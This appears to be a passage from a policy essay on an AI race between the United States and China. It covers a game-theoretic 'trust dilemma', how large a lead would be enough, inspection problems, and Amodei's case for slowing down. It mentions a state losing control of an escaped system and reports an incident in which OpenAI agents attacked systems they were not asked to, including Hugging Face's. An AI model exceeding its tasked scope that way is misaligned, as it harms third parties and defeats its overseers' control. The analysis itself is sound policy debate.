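The second danger is that the state loses control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a system able to defeat every army in the world would by definition threaten its owner if it escaped control. Such an advantage would also require extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third danger is that, if the United States won, a few officials or executives could use the system to overpower their own country and end the democracy that winning was meant to protect.

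Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration the payoffs are as follows, with the first number in each pair for country A:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so A needs only a little trust in B. This result depends heavily on winning alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, A would need to be more than 50% sure that B would hold back. At 10 or more, A would never do better by holding back, however much it trusted B. Supporters and opponents of a race therefore disagree mainly about how good or bad winning would be.

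They assume the decisive advantage without arguing for it, since their aim is to show that the case for racing contradicts itself. If the advantage would be smaller, as the nuclear monopoly suggests it might be, the first danger shrinks because a rival has less reason to attack. But governments also race for smaller advantages. The Soviet Union and the United States each built over a thousand ICBMs without expecting them to be decisive. The argument is therefore stronger against people who promise dominance than against those who only want to avoid falling behind.

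The weakest assumption is that governments are well informed, since American leaders badly misjudged German, Soviet and Japanese progress. Such mistakes can start a race that neither side would have chosen.

Katzke and Futerman hope that inspectors could check whether countries were keeping an agreement, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That expectation seemed more reasonable in 2024, when they were imagining a government project, than it does now. The most likely builders of superintelligence are companies that use the same chips, and often the same models, to serve ordinary customers. An inspector could count the chips but would struggle to tell what the company was using them for.

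### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei accepts much of this danger but thinks a lead can help avoid it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he argues that developers should slow down so safety research can keep up. One of his reasons is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over China, to give them "breathing room".

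If the United States is seven months ahead, it can delay reaching a dangerous level of ability by up to seven months and still get there no later than China. It could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14, but either would use up the whole lead. Seven months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic has said that quick action to close gaps in export controls and deter distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, according to a summary on the website gu-log (2026).

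This suggests a better argument for a state project than the hope of dominance. Pooling the five leading developers would extend the American lead by roughly nine months, to about 16 months. It would also remove the pressure each company feels from its American competitors, who are closer behind it than Chinese developers are. Amodei says companies cannot legally agree to some kinds of slowdown without the government's help, and a single project would not need such an agreement. But the project would have to use the extra months for safety instead of pressing ahead, which would be difficult for a body Congress had funded to win a race.

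Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead is enough. She asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. From American policy, she concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". She thinks the worry is more psychological than technical, because Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to fear, such as talent or electricity, while tests still show Chinese models months behind. If she is right, people can always use "get ahead first" to justify putting off a slowdown.

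The missile gap supports her, since the United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead. Amodei could answer that the lead should be as long as the safety work takes, which is sensible, but nobody knows how long that is. Letting AI improve itself would probably widen the gap with China fastest, but it would conflict with the purpose of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a legal speed limit to prevent full self-improvement.

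China has not welcomed the idea that the United States would use a lead in AI to proceed cautiously. It dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Amodei has written of both breathing room and "robust military superiority", and the same lead could provide either. If the United States merged its AI laboratories, Chinese leaders would have to guess whether it meant to use the extra months for safety tests or for weapons, and assuming safety tests would be a serious risk.
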